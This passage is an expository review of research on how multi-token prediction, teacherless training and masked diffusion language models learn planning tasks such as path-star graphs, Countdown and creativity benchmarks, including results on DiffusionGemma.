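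Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for MTP in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. They trained an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters on a million G(5,5) graphs. The model wrote every test path correctly when trained with three heads. With next-token prediction, it reached 97% accuracy on the training graphs but only 20% on new ones, so it had largely memorised its training data. On G(2,5), two heads were enough for 100% accuracy with 500,000 training graphs.

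This conflicts with Zuhri and colleagues' result, in which four heads failed on G(5,5). Huang and colleagues used more than three times as many graphs, a somewhat larger model, simpler heads and a different learning rate, and nobody has tested these differences one at a time. Their results also show that the heads don't have to reach the goal. From the centre of a five-node path, three heads stop one node short of the goal and two heads stop two nodes short. Heads that reach further make the intermediate predictions easier, but a model with enough data can apparently manage with less reach.

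### How MTP could teach backward reasoning

Huang and colleagues also analysed mathematically why MTP might lead a model to work backward from the goal. They used a simplified two-layer transformer, two heads and the smallest interesting graph, with two arms and three nodes per path. One of their examples has the edges 3-7, 6-0, 7-2 and 3-6, followed by the goal 0 and the start 3. The answer is 3 6 0, and 6 is the hard token.

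The solution they describe uses two layers. In the first, every position copies the token just before it, so the final position, which holds the start, obtains the goal 0, and the position of the 0 in the edge 6-0 obtains the 6. In the second, the final position searches the edge list for the 0 and reads the 6 stored there, which is one step back from the goal.

The second head makes the first layer easy to train. The head's target is the goal, which always stands just before the final position, so the first layer learns to copy the preceding token. In the simplified model, this head reads directly from the first layer, so its training signal does not pass through the untrained second layer. Huang and colleagues prove that training the first layer this way, then freezing it and training the second, leads to the backward solution. They also prove that next-token training initially pushes the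 first layer away from copying the preceding token.

The proof covers much less than the experiments. It requires two separate training phases, a prompt that puts the goal immediately before the start, and a second head connected to the first layer. It also covers only one backward step, while the main difficulty on longer paths seems to be following a chain of them. Even on the three-node path, the solution is incomplete, because after the model writes the 6, it outputs 6 again instead of 0.

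For larger models, the evidence is observational. When the three-head model chose the first node on G(5,5), its attention (the weight it gives to each part of the input) was mostly on the goal, while the next-token model's was mostly on the start. The three-head model's attention pattern is consistent with backward reasoning but does not show that the model traces each intermediate node.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether MTP helps only by avoiding the cheat. They used small binary trees, in which every intermediate node branches, so the cheat does not work. Next-token models began to learn this task as data and model size increased, but MTP still did better in most settings. MTP therefore seems to provide a better training signal for planning, in addition to avoiding the cheat.

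Multi-token prediction also improved accuracy on two other lookahead tasks, though by very different amounts. On logic puzzles that require finding true-or-false values that satisfy 45 conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token prediction to 87.5% with seven heads. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports a much larger gain on its own version of Countdown, from 33.1% to 57.3% with its longest prediction horizon.

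In an earlier analysis, *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn a single fixed graph from example paths, whereas path-star models receive a new graph in every prompt. A next-token model may learn routes from A to B and from B to C without inferring that C can be reached from A. Zhong and colleagues show that, in a simplified one-layer model, predicting two tokens ahead can teach such unseen connections, though it can also teach edges that do not exist.

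### Separate predictions and joint plans

Even perfect MTP does not guarantee that the model's internal state at each position summarises everything in the past that matters for the future. Hu and colleagues prove this with four equally likely sequences: DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. The last two letters match after D and differ after S. In both cases, each of those letters, taken on its own, is equally likely to be A or B. Each head's best prediction is therefore the same after D as after S, so the model can represent them identically without increasing its loss.

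The heads predict each future token separately and never have to represent how the tokens fit together. A transformer can still attend to the D or S when it generates the last letter, so the theorem does not imply that its output will be wrong. This limitation also matters less on the path-star task, where only one answer is correct and predicting every node separately is enough to determine the path. In ordinary writing, where many continuations are possible, a model could predict each of several future words as well as possible without having a plan that connects them.

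## Diffusion language models as another way to predict many tokens

Discrete diffusion models also learn to predict many tokens at once, but they can write an answer over several steps and in any order. Bachmann and Nagarajan listed diffusion among the alternatives to next-token prediction but did not test it. In later experiments, diffusion models learned the path-star task from far fewer examples than next-token models, mainly because they can start at the goal and work backward.

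### Training and generation by unmasking

In the masked form of discrete diffusion, the model learns to fill in blanks. Training uses a series of noise levels from 1 to T. At level t, the procedure hides each answer token with probability t/T, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the prompt and the tokens that remain visible, including any that come later in the answer. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, write the loss to minimise as a weighted sum, which in the notation used for teacher-forcing is

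L = E[ Σₜ w(t) Σₙ − log P(rₙ | p, r⁽ᵗ⁾) ]

Here r⁽ᵗ⁾ is the partly hidden answer, and n runs over the hidden tokens. The hidden share rises in equal steps, so the weight w(t) is 1/t, which offsets the larger number of hidden tokens at higher levels.

At level T, the model sees no answer tokens at all, which is the situation in teacherless training. Ye and colleagues therefore describe teacherless training as a special case of diffusion without the gradual masking and unmasking. At lower levels, the diffusion model gets easier versions of the same problem. For the small G(3,4) graph, where the answer is 4 8 2 7, they include these:

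| Answer in the input | To find the 8 | To find the 2 |
|---|---|---|
| • • • • | Two steps back from the goal | One step back from the goal |
| 4 • 2 7 | One step back from the 2 | Already visible |
| 4 8 • 7 | Already visible | One step back from the 7, or forward from the 8 |

In teacher-forcing and teacherless training, the model always has to predict the 8 with the 2 hidden, which is the hardest case. Diffusion training sometimes leaves the 2 visible, and the model can then find the 8 with a single lookup. The model can still use the Clever Hans cheat when the 8 is visible and the 2 is hidden, but the cheat no longer removes all the useful practice.

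*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) describes how LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, generates text. The prompt stays visible while the answer starts fully masked, and the model reveals the answer over several steps. A common rule is to keep the tokens the model is most confident about and predict the rest again. In the small graph, the model could copy the 4 and the 7 from the prompt, then find the 2, then use the 2 to find the 8. A teacherless model has to do all of this internally in one pass.

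Working in steps also helps with MTP's problem of predicting words separately. A diffusion model can base each step's predictions on the words it has already filled in, though words filled in during the same step can still conflict.

### A task that reversal does not solve

Ye and colleagues tested diffusion on a path-finding task with one distracting branch. They varied how far ahead the model had to look to choose correctly, from zero to five steps. They also made the task symmetric, so reversing the answers only swaps the easy and hard cases.

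With 50,000 training examples and a small three-layer transformer, the diffusion model solved every case. Next-token prediction solved only the cases that required looking zero or one step ahead, and training on reversed answers solved only those that required looking furthest ahead. Each did barely better than guessing on its remaining cases. The teacherless model could not fit its training data and produced paths that did not exist in the graph.

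Next-token models with up to 1.5 billion parameters still failed at some distances. Only a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, pretrained on ordinary text and then fine-tuned on the task, succeeded at all of them.

Ye and colleagues then looked at a choice that required three steps of lookahead. Even when the diffusion model could see only the tokens before that choice, as a next-token model does, its loss was lower than the next-token model's. This suggests that it had learned something from the easier versions of the problem that it could use on the hardest one, much as models did from the intermediate goals in Frydenlund's experiments.

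Diffusion also outperformed next-token prediction on Countdown, a number puzzle. With four numbers, an 85-million-parameter diffusion model solved 91.5% of the puzzles and a next-token model of the same size solved 45.8%. With five numbers, they solved 46.6% and 5.1%. The diffusion model used Ye and colleagues' method of giving harder tokens more weight, but an earlier diffusion method without it still solved 83.1% of the four-number puzzles.

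The next-token model often got the arithmetic wrong in the last equation of its solution. To reach 87 from 16, 4, 40 and 51, it wrote 51 − 40 = 11, then 16 × 4 = 64, and finally 11 + 64 = 87, though that sum is 75. The arithmetic was wrong in 0.2% of its first equations and 48.9% of its last ones. The model had apparently chosen its first steps without a workable plan and then written the target as the result of the last equation, whether or not it was correct.

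Most of the diffusion model's advantage on the four-number puzzles came from training rather than from writing in steps, since it still solved 75% of them when it had to write its whole solution in a single step, as a teacherless model does. The extra steps mattered much more on the five-number puzzles, where its accuracy fell to 12.7% with a single step.

### Why diffusion needs fewer path-star examples

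Trainin and colleagues compared next-token and diffusion models on path-star graphs. Both were 12-layer transformers with about 21.5 million parameters, trained with the same settings. The next-token models could use only earlier tokens, while the diffusion models could use tokens on both sides. Each run trained on up to 50 million graphs, all of them new, and each comparison used ten random seeds. A model counted as having learned the task once its accuracy stayed above 95% for ten checks in a row.

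As the graphs grew, the number of examples needed rose much more slowly for diffusion models than for next-token models, which sometimes needed more than 50 million. Larger models of both kinds learned from fewer examples, but diffusion models still needed fewer than next-token models.

The order in which the diffusion models wrote their answers helps explain the gap. When they filled in one node at a time, they started at the goal and worked back to the centre, so each new node required only one lookup. The next-token models' accuracy rose in two jumps, and Trainin and colleagues link the first to single-edge lookups. The diffusion models needed only these lookups, and their accuracy rose in a single jump that coincided with that first one.

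Three variations of the task support this explanation:

- With reversed answers, both kinds of model needed only single lookups.
- With the first choice already given, both again needed only single lookups.
- With the first choice as the only token to predict, both had to trace the whole path internally.

The two kinds of model needed about the same number of examples in each variation, so the diffusion models' advantage on the standard task seems to come from avoiding the long internal computation rather than from learning it more efficiently.

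The strategy worked less well when the diffusion models wrote faster. On G(2,20), they placed 99.96% of nodes correctly when they wrote one node per step and 99.6% when they wrote two. Accuracy fell to 75.6% with four nodes per step and 35.6% with eight. This is consistent with the results of teacherless training, which requires the model to predict all the nodes at once and failed completely on the same graph shape.

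Diffusion models do not always learn the backward strategy reliably. Frydenlund's iterative models did not learn it. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* reports near-perfect accuracy on G(5,5) for standard diffusion, but also unstable training. Random masking trains the model on every possible order, but only the backward order provides a robust learning signal.

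Trainin and colleagues qualify their result in two ways. First, next-token models also exceeded 95% accuracy on most graph shapes when trained to predict both the edge list and the answer. Models trained on the answer alone, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment, failed even with 50 million examples. Trainin and colleagues suggest that predicting the list makes the model represent the graph's structure, but they leave the exact reason open.

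The diffusion models also found a backward shortcut instead of learning to look ahead. That is fine for the path-star task, but it makes the result a weaker guide to problems with no easy place to start. Trainin and colleagues also tried a graph with branches at both ends, which the diffusion model solved by working outward from the middle. However, the middle node was given in the puzzle, so the model still had an easy starting point. Ye and colleagues' symmetric task is a better test of planning without a favoured direction, though it has only one distracting branch.

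### Tasks with many right answers

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with many correct answers, unlike the path-star task, which has one. Bachmann commented on a draft but was not an author. The paper measures "algorithmic creativity", the share of a model's outputs that obey the rules of the task, do not appear in the training data and do not repeat one another.

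In the sibling task, a model learns about a fixed set of families from examples. It must then write new combinations of two children followed by their parent. Nagarajan and colleagues compare this to the pun "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer needs it before writing the question.

Suppose there are 10 parents with 20 children each. A model that chooses the parent first only has to learn each child's parent, which is 10 × 20 = 200 facts. It can then pick any two children of the chosen parent.

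A next-token model is given both children before it predicts the parent, so it can look up the parent they share. This is another Clever Hans cheat, and because of it, training doesn't push the model to plan the parent in advance. The model must instead learn which second child can follow each first child. If it learns each pair separately, it needs on the order of 10 × 20² = 4,000 examples. With m parents and n children each, this requirement grows as m·n², compared with m·n for a model that plans the parent first.

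The larger estimate assumes that the model does not work out the families from overlapping pairs. Doing so would reduce the number it needs. Nagarajan and colleagues expect next-token prediction to be inefficient here but not to fail outright, and they expect its disadvantage to shrink as the training set grows.

Putting the parent first should remove the need to plan. This helped next-token models, but they still performed much worse than teacherless models trained on the original order. The cheat may therefore be only part of the explanation.

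For the other three tasks, changing the order can't help. In one, the model learns a large graph and has to find three nodes that are all connected to each other. The three nodes are interchangeable, so whichever two come first, the model must account for the third when it chooses them. In another, it writes a shuffled list of edges that form a circle, such as 3-7, 1-5, 7-1, 5-3. The last task is the same except that the edges form a line. Every order of the edges is equally valid, so reordering the examples produces the same task.

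In this study, unlike in the 2024 paper, Nagarajan and colleagues combined the teacherless objective with ordinary next-token training, and their transformers generated text autoregressively, using their own output as input instead of dummy tokens. The results therefore show what the teacherless objective can add to standard training, not how well it works alone.

The combined training raised creativity on all four tasks for Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model already trained on ordinary text. The gain was nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks. Next-token models lost most of their score by repeating training examples, and the combined training greatly reduced this repetition.

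These scores also relied on a separate technique. Nagarajan and colleagues put a random string of letters before each training example and gave the model a new string for each output. Without the strings, Gemma's creativity was close to zero.

Among small models, diffusion did better than teacherless training. A diffusion model with 90 million parameters scored up to five times as high as a next-token transformer of similar size. Adding the teacherless objective to that transformer brought little or no gain, in line with MTP's poorer results at small sizes. The diffusion model also did better on the tasks with no favoured order, so its benefit may extend beyond finding an easy direction.

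The evidence from ordinary language is much weaker. Nagarajan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of several sizes to summarise news articles and compared five summaries of each article. At a given level of quality, the combined training made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied on one dataset, but the results on the other were inconsistent. The smallest models' summaries were no more varied on either dataset. Summary quality improved more consistently than variety. Summarising leaves much less room for variety than the artificial tasks do.

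### Diffusion models in use

Google released DiffusionGemma, an open diffusion model with about 25 billion parameters, in June 2026. In *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) present speed as its main advantage and recommend the standard Gemma 4 where quality matters most. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model's score on Sudoku puzzles rose from 0% to 84.4% after training on such puzzles, but does not compare it with a next-token model given the same training.

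Trainin and colleagues gave DiffusionGemma and four other models a few worked examples of planning problems. DiffusionGemma did best on Countdown and Sudoku but poorly on travel planning, largely because its answers did not follow the required format. The models differed in size and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of diffusion.

DiffusionGemma also writes long texts in blocks of 256 tokens and finishes each block before it starts the next. When Trainin and colleagues made their own path-star model write a ten-node path in two blocks, it wrote the first block forward and worked backward only in the second. The original problem may therefore return when a plan extends beyond one block, because the model must commit to the beginning before it has written the end.
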